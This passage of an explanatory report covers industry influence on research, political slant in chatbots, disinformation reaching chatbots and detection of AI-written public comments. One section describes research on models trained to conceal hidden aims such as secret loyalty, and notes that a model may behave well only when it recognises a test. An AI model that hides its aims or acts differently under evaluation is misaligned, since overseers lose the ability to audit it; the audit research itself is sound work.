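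*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how the choice of a significance threshold could favour a company. When Meta's own researchers studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. A later collaboration between Meta and academics found that people who left the platform before the 2020 US election voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The probability of a result like that by chance was 1.5%, or 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Because the corrected figure was above their 5% threshold, the researchers did not count the result as an effect, although it would have counted under the 10% threshold used in the well-being study.

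Correcting for many tests is good practice, as the example of the 20 trials shows, so each study's threshold could be defended on its own. The difference between the thresholds is visible only when someone compares the studies.

### What audits can and cannot catch

Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, said there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases" (Medical Xpress, 2017). Auditors do have several partial checks.

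Readers can learn from a funding disclosure who might have wanted a particular result, but not whether the funder got it. Disclosure also relies on researchers to report their own ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editor appeared in the records. A legislator may also never see the disclosure, since a policy brief can cite a paper without repeating its funding statement. In the case of the heart drugs, a reader who knew who had paid Morganroth would still have needed to know that his method measured the wrong thing.

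Preregistration catches researchers who change their hypothesis or analysis after seeing the data. In the tutoring example, it would stop a researcher from testing 20 school subjects and reporting only the one that improved. It would not catch a company that preregistered 20 separate trials and publicised one, unless somebody counted the registrations. A company can also run private tests first and preregister the design that worked. In a stricter version, called a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish whatever the result. Registered reports also fail if the company has already looked at the data.

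Publishing a trial's full protocol doesn't seem to remove the sponsorship effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public full protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Open data lets outsiders repeat the calculations, try other reasonable analyses and look for fabricated or missing records. It can't reveal data that the sponsor withheld or never collected. During the 2020 election study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms. A reader who had the complete dataset but didn't know about these measures might have concluded that the platforms normally had so little harmful content. The researchers had preregistered the study, but its first papers did not mention the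 measures.

Of these tools, only a register of all commissioned studies directly targets the 19 hidden trials. If sponsors had to list every study before it began, an auditor who found 20 entries and one publication could ask about the other 19. Medicine has registers of clinical trials, but journals that publish technology research don't usually require registration. A company that tests its product on users every day could also leave out unwelcome findings by calling them routine product work. A register wouldn't stop selective sharing of other people's research, because every study in the pamphlet could be registered, published and independent.

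Independent replication is the best check on a chance result. If the tutoring software has no effect, a new trial has a 95% chance of finding none. But a replication that copies a misleading method will probably get the same misleading answer, as would have happened for years with the heart drugs. Outsiders often can't replicate research on a platform, because only the company can change what millions of users see. Replication also takes time, and a committee may vote before anyone has finished.

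### Auditing a study of AI persuasion

Chen and colleagues' experiments comparing chatbots with campaign advertisements are a useful case for these tools. The researchers declare funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports work on the risks of AI. Coefficient Giving doesn't sell chatbots or advertisements, but a funder worried about AI might find a large persuasive effect more useful than a small one. Disclosure lets readers consider this possibility, though nothing in the paper suggests the funder influenced the result.

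Chen and colleagues preregistered both experiments and report where they departed from the plan. In the second experiment, they changed how they averaged results across issues to allow for effects that varied by issue. They say the results hold under either method. The new method tends to give wider confidence intervals, so the change is unlikely to have been an attempt to exaggerate the results.

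No one could have anticipated when the plan was written that the minimum-wage advertisement would fail to play. Chen and colleagues adjusted the figure they took from their earlier study from 9.7 percentage points to 5.9, which widened the chatbots' lead from about 4 points to almost 8. Chatbots did better either way, but the size of their lead depends on this adjustment. A careful reader would want to check it, and could do so with the individual responses from both studies.

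A register would show whether Coefficient Giving had paid for other persuasion experiments and what those experiments found. There is already some evidence that these researchers publish weak results, such as Kalla's finding on stealth persuasion and the lack of a consistent gap between chatbots and human persuaders in their earlier paper.

Replication has already been informative. When Chen and colleagues reused the British researchers' instruction to provide information, it no longer had an overall advantage. The contests with debaters and canvassers support Chen and colleagues' own finding that chatbots are more persuasive than people, although those contests did not involve advertisements.

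Preregistration, data sharing and replication don't test whether it is fair to compare a short advertisement with a much longer chat. A sponsor who wanted chatbots to look powerful could choose that comparison and still pass all three checks. Campaigns do buy short advertisements, so there is a good reason to make the comparison. But a legislator who read only that chatbots beat advertisements would not learn how much more time the chatbots had.

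### Cheap studies and invented references

AI could make selective publication much cheaper. If a researcher needs two weeks to analyze existing school records, 59 such analyses would take her more than two years. An AI that needed an hour for each would finish in under three days. If all the analyses used the same records, their errors would be correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive would be lower than the 95% expected from independent analyses. It could still be high, and the sponsor would need to publish only one result. Studies that recruit people would remain more expensive because participants must be paid.

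Sponsors could also use AI to produce literature reviews in bulk. Fifty reviews that cite the same three favourable trials contain no more evidence than one, but an aide who keeps seeing those trials may count them repeatedly, like the policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model. No known study has measured whether sponsors are doing this. The same tools could help an auditor search for unpublished trials or notice that fifty reviews rely on three sources.

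The best-documented problem so far, invented sources, is much cruder. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. The 237-page report appeared in July 2025. According to Newsday (2025), Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it, including academic works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal judge. Rudge became suspicious when he saw a book he had never heard of attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford.

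Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that Deloitte, which had the department's agreement to use AI to help analyse computer code, also used it to complete citations and summarise a court case. Deloitte conceded that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause. It demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value.

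Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and added a note about AI to the report's methodology. Deloitte said the note covered the agreed work on computer code, which was probably not the use that caused the errors. The recommendations stayed the same. That could mean they never depended on the false references, or that Deloitte had used the references to make conclusions it had already reached look better supported.

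As with Alaska's invented citations, there is no sign that anyone wanted the false references. The sponsoring department had paid for advice on whether its own system worked properly. The case is therefore evidence of carelessness in paid research, not of a sponsorship effect.

Anyone with a library catalogue could have noticed that the books were missing. The report also cited an article by Terry Carney that does exist, though it got the title wrong, and checking that citation would have taken more care. According to a journalist's enquiry to the department, the report cited the article to support a point about software design, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Software that only checks whether a reference exists would accept that citation once someone corrected the title. It would also accept a report whose references were all real and accurately described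 but which left out every study that disagreed.

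## Slanted answers from ordinary chatbots, and tests that look for the slant

A chatbot can favour one side of a political question even when the user only wants information. It may stress one side's arguments, leave out the other's, or rely on sources that one side wrote. This slant can come from the model's training text, from a choice by its developer or by a company that builds a product on it, or from material that outsiders put online for chatbots to find.

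Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, traced one slant to training data. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text used to train models, and when they trained a model further on this material, it became more favourable to the Chinese government. This experiment is good evidence that state media can cause a slant, even if developers don't intend one. The researchers also found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, but this is only a correlation. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media in training text in 114 languages.

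Developers can also choose a slant. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of xAI's Grok, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also set a slant through the system prompt, and a mild one would attract much less attention than Grok's did.

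Outsiders can't change the model or its instructions, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so a newly published page can soon affect what they say. Investigators can test for this by turning off web search. If the slant disappears, it probably came from the pages the chatbot found.

### Accurate summaries that shift opinions

Shu and colleagues tested whether a model's ordinary slant affects readers. They had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers asked the model to write the default version as a historian and teacher, and gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt for the other two. All the summaries were factually accurate.

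Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

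The default summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. Their effect would be 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale, similar to the shift Lin and colleagues' chatbots produced when openly arguing for a presidential candidate. The liberal summaries had about the same effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

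Both events involved causes that the left tends to support, so any account more sympathetic than Wikipedia's would count as liberal. But GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing when describing other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. The experiment tested only one model, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI intended the liberal framing. The article does not report whether readers noticed it.

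Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible, though Kalla's eight-week experiment with stealth persuasion found almost no effect.

### Biased assistants and the people who used them

People who discuss a decision with a slanted assistant may be swayed more than people who read one summary. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans work with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the liberal and conservative versions by instructing the model to lean that way, and did not tell participants about the slant.

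In one task, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Four-fifths of them began by asking what the topic was, much as they would with a search engine. On topics that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative assistant had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift than Democrats who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually favour, both Democrats and Republicans who used the conservative assistant had about four times the odds of such a shift compared with those who used the neutral one.

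In the other task, each participant played a mayor who had to divide money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the assistant and then revised it. The table shows the changes, in percentage points of the total budget, that people made after using an assistant slanted toward the opposite political side.

| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
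| Democrats with the conservative assistant | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal assistant | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These changes are measured from each group's first budget, so they include any change that a neutral assistant would also have caused. Some of the smaller changes could not be distinguished from the neutral group's, but the changes to education could be, in both parties. The conservative and liberal assistants used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

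Of the people given a biased assistant, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This is weak evidence that noticing a slant gives no protection, because the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference and the researchers did not randomly assign people to notice. If some people were guessing, the 54% also overstates how many detected the slant.

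Writing assistants can influence people through the words they suggest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that kept suggesting text for one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people without an assistant, and their views in a later survey had also shifted toward it.

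*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shifts on political issues across 2,582 participants. Most did not realise that the assistant's suggestions were biased. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote also had more effect than similar arguments that people simply read. Fisher and colleagues describe earlier findings on such assistants as mixed, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task. An aide who accepts suggested sentences in a memo could be influenced in this way and would also pass the slant on to the memo's readers.

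People may prefer an assistant that misleads them, so user complaints are an unreliable way to find slant. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. People rated a chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative than one that argued against it, and afterwards they trusted AI more.

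### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online, falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, until X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos.

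By the next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim to users who asked whether anyone had accused Talarico. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* attributes this finding to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, cited pages that did not mention the matter.

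The chatbots had run into a data void, a subject with little or no reliable information yet. A few hours after the video appeared, most of the web content about the accusation came from people spreading it. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots or just benefited from them. The group did not need to know how chatbots work, since posting the video widely was enough.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social-media post could. This may not be true, because no one has published a figure for how many people asked chatbots about the claim. The harm could still be serious for those who did ask, because many had probably seen the video and wanted to know whether to believe it. There is no evidence that the answers changed votes. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) quotes a report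 by Harvard's Ash Center that found no standout case of a deepfake significantly misleading voters by late October.

Storm-1516 had gotten false claims into chatbots' answers before. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about an insult the group had falsely attributed to a Moldovan politician, and six repeated the attribution as fact. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* links such failures to web search. The chatbots in NewsGuard's tests declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024, but none a year later.

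#### How often planted claims get through

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian disinformation vary widely with the questions asked. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots the following month with 13 questions and found that 5% of 416 answers supported Russian disinformation. Different questions could easily have given a different figure, because the chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked about details that no mainstream outlet had covered. An obscure clause in a bill could be one such detail.

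For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. So a voter checking a rumour may do better with a chatbot than a search engine, at least once fact-checkers have had time to respond.

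#### Candidates who write for chatbots

Candidates also try to affect what chatbots say about them, usually by legitimate means. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes CampSight, a system from the liberal-leaning group Run for Something that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates. Tracking with CampSight showed that chatbots did not recognise the race for the board of a transit district near Denver. One candidate therefore got himself and his opponents profiled on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race.

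That probably helped voters. But a campaign could use the same method to supply nearly all of a chatbot's information about a minor race, and voters would get the candidate's own account in the chatbot's neutral tone. If the answer did not name its source, this would be covert influence even if every word was true. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Appearing in Common Crawl could affect future models' answers even when they don't search the web.

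### Asking the same question from both sides

A simple test for slant uses matched prompts. A tester asks a model to argue for a bus levy, then asks it in the same words to argue against the levy. If the first essay is confident and detailed and the second is short and full of warnings, the answers are slanted towards the levy. Because the test compares two answers from the same model, the tester doesn't have to define a perfectly neutral essay.

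*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used this method with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A model graded whether the two answers in each pair showed the same depth, quality and willingness to help.

| Model | Pairs rated even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

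The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's model was scoring itself and its rivals. It did not give itself the highest score, and Anthropic also tried other graders, including GPT-5, but models trained on similar text may miss the same biases. The test used single questions about American politics, so it could miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

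*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tested models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. Bias appeared mostly in response to emotionally charged questions, and strongly liberal wording affected the models more than strongly conservative wording did.

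OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of political answers could be biased. Both companies published their methods, but each chose its own definition of bias, and outsiders can't check a figure that depends on private conversations.

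### What a score leaves out

The rules for scoring answers can change a test's result as much as the model does. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the false claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI presented one false story as a French magazine's reporting and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the story. NPR did not count this as a debunk, and a reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have missed the caveat. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

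Refusals cause a similar problem. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't repeat the falsehood, so the two failure rates don't measure how often each group spread propaganda.

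The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a test of four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. But an earlier version of Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test. Both results could be right, since a model may argue equally well for each side when asked and still lean one way in which facts it reports. In the news test, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three faults, so it is of little use for measuring slant.

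Comparing a chatbot's answers in different languages can help locate the cause of a slant. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models answered the same questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave about 1.5 times as many propaganda-biased answers as OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Chinese, but no more than o3-mini-high in English. Differences between the Chinese and English training text could explain such gaps, but the developer could also have deliberately tuned the model for one market. Chatbots can also cite web sources in another language. NewsGuard found Copilot citing an English-language site, part of a network of fake news sites, for a false claim about a petition in Taiwan.

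### Why neutrality has no agreed zero point

Matched prompts can show that a model treats two sides differently, but not whether it should. Suppose 60% of voters support a bus levy, 90% of transport economists expect it to reduce traffic, and the two main parties are on opposite sides. A chatbot's summary of the debate might give each party half the space, divide the space according to public opinion, or report mainly what the economists expect. Each approach could reasonably be called neutral, and each would look slanted to someone who preferred another.

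The slant measured in these experiments also depends on the baseline. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia, so their results show that GPT-4o's summaries made readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did. If Wikipedia leans left, GPT-4o leans further left than the results suggest, and if Wikipedia leans right, GPT-4o might be close to the centre. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the supposedly neutral assistant moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually favour. The assistant may have had a hidden slant, or people may have liked those policies once they understood them.

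Differences between models are easier to establish. If one assistant mentions a bill's cost in 90% of its summaries and another in 40%, a legislature can ask why without first agreeing on the ideal summary. A slant that all the assistants share would not show up in this comparison.

### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

Political-bias tests look for slanted answers, whatever their cause. Researchers have also tested whether auditors can discover an aim that someone has trained into a model and the model conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring programs used in training would reward, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

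Three of the four teams found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. One team's failure doesn't prove that conversation is never enough, but a legislature that buys an assistant normally has no more access than that team had.

Automated auditors did worse on the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic reports that an AI agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts.

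*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later tested a wider range of aims. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An automated auditor did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts, while tools for examining the model's internals helped less. This suggests that outsiders who can only ask a model questions can still detect hidden behaviour, although the auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model to hide it.

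Researchers had given each of these models an aim, and the auditors had good reason to expect one. An auditor of a commercial assistant would not know whether it had one, so she would have to decide when to stop looking. Finding nothing after three days would be reassuring only if her methods usually caught aims of that kind.

### A slant confined to one bill

A slant on a single bill would be very hard to find with a general test. Anthropic's test covers 150 topics, with an average of nine pairs of prompts per topic. If a model treated both sides evenly in 95% of the pairs on 149 topics but failed all nine pairs on the other, its overall score would be 94.4% instead of 95%. If the test didn't cover the bill's subject, the slant would not change the score.

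Someone who already suspected an assistant of slanting its summaries of the bill could test it with fairly few summaries. Suppose rival assistants leave out the bill's cost in 20% of summaries and the suspect assistant does so in 40%. About 80 summaries from the suspect assistant and 80 from its rivals would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the tester would have to know which bill to test and which omission to count. If a legislature ran this test on 10,000 bills, about 500 would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if the assistant had no slant. With a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely, the same chance of detection would take about 290 summaries from each side for every bill, or nearly 6 million in all.

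The slant might also appear only for one kind of user. A model could give students balanced answers and favour a company only when the conversation suggests that the user works for a legislative committee. Testers could pose as aides and compare the answers, but a product sold to a legislature may have its own system prompt, search sources and account settings, which outside testers would not have. They would need to test the version that aides use, with realistic questions and documents.

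A model might also recognise a test and behave well during it. An auditor could avoid this problem by reading saved conversations between aides and the assistant, which show what it said when nobody was testing it. She could then give other models the same questions and documents, and look for facts that only the official assistant left out. For answers that relied on web search, she would also need copies of the pages the assistant found, because a planted page may have changed or disappeared by the time of the audit.

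## Detecting hidden campaigns: text, identities and coordination

An agency that receives thousands of letters usually can't inspect the model that may have written them, or the instructions someone gave it. The agency has the text, the senders' names and any patterns it finds across messages. The text may indicate that an AI wrote a letter, and the named sender can say whether she agreed to it. Patterns across messages can indicate that one organiser was behind them, and sometimes who paid.

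### Comments that readers could not tell apart

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes Weiss's October 2019 test of whether a US government website would accept machine-written comments and whether readers would notice them. Idaho had asked for federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, and the public had a month to comment online. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, after changing the place names to Idaho ones.

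A program on an old laptop then submitted 1,001 of the model's comments in about four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the website received. Weiss later withdrew them and told the agency which ones they were.

To test whether people could spot the machine-written comments, Weiss recruited readers online and gave them six easy examples. The 108 who got at least five right each judged 20 more comments, drawn from 50 machine-written ones and 50 others, and could earn a cash bonus for accuracy. They were right 49.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 47.7% to 51.6%), no better than chance.

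However, Weiss read 2,082 of the model's comments and discarded about half because they were incoherent or off topic. The comments in the reading test were also shorter than 500 characters, and the readers were not agency staff. They judged one comment at a time, so they had little chance to notice phrases that recurred across the batch. Current models need far less selection than GPT-2 did, so the hand-picking is a weaker objection now than it was in 2019.

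The website's technical records were more revealing than the text. The first 897 comments came from a single internet address at Weiss's university, and then the site apparently began to block it. Weiss sent the rest through 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and met no further obstacle. Counting submissions by address would have exposed most of the operation within a day or two.

Older campaigns were easier to detect from their text. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Software wrote many of them by swapping synonyms in a fixed template. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 6,561 versions, but an analyst who works out the template can identify all of them. Researchers used this method to attribute 17 million comments to 20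 campaigns. It may not work on comments written by a language model, which doesn't need a template.

### What AI authorship proves

Software can sometimes find regularities that readers miss. Some detectors measure how predictable each word would be to a language model, and others learn from large collections of human-written and machine-written text. Short texts give both kinds less evidence, and editing can remove the regularities they rely on. A detector's accuracy on long, unedited essays is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a four-sentence letter that somebody has reworded. An agency would need to test the detector on letters like those it receives, including edited ones.

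Even a perfect detector would show only that an AI had written the words. A person with a disability may dictate a few points to an assistant and send the letter it drafts, which still expresses her own views. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications and writes objections for people who live nearby. Its customers may send far more objections than they would have written themselves, but they do oppose the plans. A detector would also miss a forged letter written without AI.

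*SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed the disputed emails to the South Coast air district, draws the same distinction. The committee proposed to protect people who use AI for their own comments, up to the volume one person might ordinarily send, and to outlaw using AI to pretend that someone had contacted the government. Two civil-liberties groups objected that officials had no clear way to tell which comments came from an AI and might have to question members of the public to find out. California requires large AI developers to provide detection tools, but the committee describes these as covering audio, images and video, so they would not solve the problem.

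A letter's claims may matter more than its author. One of Weiss's machine-written comments came from a supposed social worker with 35 years' experience in Idaho. An official who gave that experience any weight would have been deceived. But an official could assess another comment's argument, that new paperwork would cause eligible people to lose their insurance, without knowing where it came from.

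### When most alarms are false

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 letters and has software that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine letters. These rates are invented. Even with software this accurate, how far the agency can trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of all letters that are forged.

| Forged letters | Forgeries flagged | Genuine letters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
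|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 50 | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | about 100 | 4% |

With 500 forgeries, the agency could treat a flag as a good reason to investigate. With 50, more than two-thirds of the same software's flags would be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would bring the share of correct flags back up to 82%. But the agency doesn't know the base rate in advance, so it can't tell from the number of flags alone which row of the table applies. About 145 flags could mean 50 forgeries, or none if the software wrongly flags 1.45% of genuine letters instead of 1%.

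Rewording the forged letters makes them harder to detect. If the software then caught only 45% of them, it would miss 275 of the 500, and the share of its flags that were correct would fall to 70%.

The example also overstates how well text detectors would work, because it assumes they can recognise forgery. Real detectors recognise AI writing, and many genuine senders now use AI. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,500 genuine letters are AI-drafted, an AI wrote all 500 forgeries, and the software catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. It will flag 450 forgeries, 1,800 genuine letters drafted with AI, and 75 genuine letters written without it. Only 19% of the flagged letters are forged. If the agency discarded them all, it would lose about four genuine letters for each forgery it removed.

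### Asking the named senders

The most direct test for forgery is to contact the people whose names are on the letters. An agency doesn't need to contact all of them. If it picks names at random, the number of replies it needs for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus five percentage points is

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

The two 0.5s come from assuming that half the letters are forged, which is the hardest case to estimate. The number of replies needed hardly depends on how many letters arrived. The agency would need 385 replies for a million letters and about 370 for 10,000. If 77 of the 385 people disown their letters, the agency can estimate that 20% are forged, give or take about four percentage points.

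That only works if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Suppose the agency had to contact 770 people to get its 385 replies. The true share of forgeries among the 770 would be 10% if all the letters from people who didn't reply were genuine, and 60% if all of them were forged. The margin of four points covers only random sampling error, and contacting another 770 people with the same response rate would not narrow the range from 10% to 60%.

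It would be better to follow up with the people already chosen, by post, by telephone and, if necessary, in person. If 700 of the 770 answered and 20% of those disowned their letters, the possible range for the whole 770 would narrow to between 18% and 27%. The South Coast district got too few replies for such a calculation to rule out much.

A forger who supplies an email address along with a stolen name can answer the agency's message and confirm the letter, so staff should look for contact details elsewhere, such as in the electoral register. They should ask the named person whether she sent or approved the letter, not whether she wrote it, since someone who approved an AI's draft could honestly say she hadn't written it. Showing her the letter would help if she had forgotten sending it.

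A detector can make this checking more efficient. In the example with 50 forgeries, staff could contact all of the roughly 145 people whose letters the detector flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. They would find most of the forgeries without discarding any letter solely because the detector flagged it, and the random sample would let them estimate how many forgeries it had missed.

These checks don't work for anonymous comments, which some US agencies accept. Californians may also comment at local public meetings under an alias. A check that exposes a forged letter can't identify the forger, and checking a random sample gives an estimate of how many letters are false without showing which of the unchecked ones are.

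How much fake letters matter depends on how officials use them. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* argues that the alarm over fake comments is overwrought and misunderstands the purpose of these consultations, but says agencies should still weed out fakes where they can do so without discouraging real comments. US agencies have to consider the relevant points people raise, but no number of comments obliges them to decide a particular way. If officials really did ignore the count, a thousand forged copies of one argument would add nothing to the first. But elected officials care how many of their constituents are angry, and fake letters can mislead them about that number.

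### Shared wording, timing and accounts

Investigators can often show that one organiser ran a set of accounts even if they don't know whether an AI wrote the posts. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published in November 2026, describes more than 400 apparently fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that sided with the chipmaker Nvidia. Model Republic, which belongs to an AI safety watchdog called the Midas Project, traces the accounts to Koios, an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business.

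The accounts had posted about Nvidia thousands of times since November 2025. Their main subject was export controls, the rules that limit which AI chips American companies can sell to China. They replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter controls. They also insulted members of Congress who criticised chip sales to China, and one account called the House committee on China and its chairman "Peabrains".

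Several things suggest that the same operator ran these accounts. After a damaging press report about Nvidia's chief executive, six accounts defended him by making the same point about the company's chips in nearly the same words. One account posted an identical reply three times in eight minutes. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American, but warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of those, which can happen when someone connects through a server in another country. The network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. Hundreds of ordinary Americans are unlikely to be interested in both chip exports and Sudan, but a firm with several clients would have a reason to post about both.

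Each sign alone has an innocent explanation. Supporters repeat one another's talking points, and many real people use software that hides their location. Coincidences also become common when investigators compare enough accounts. 400 accounts form 79,800 pairs, so if two unconnected accounts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting very similar sentences on the same day, about 80 pairs would do so by chance. The case for a common operator is much stronger when the same accounts match in several unrelated ways. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) relies on such a combination. The accounts it describes were created at around the same time, had duplicated text and portraits that looked AI-generated, and pushed the same two hashtags against Qatar in replies to politicians.

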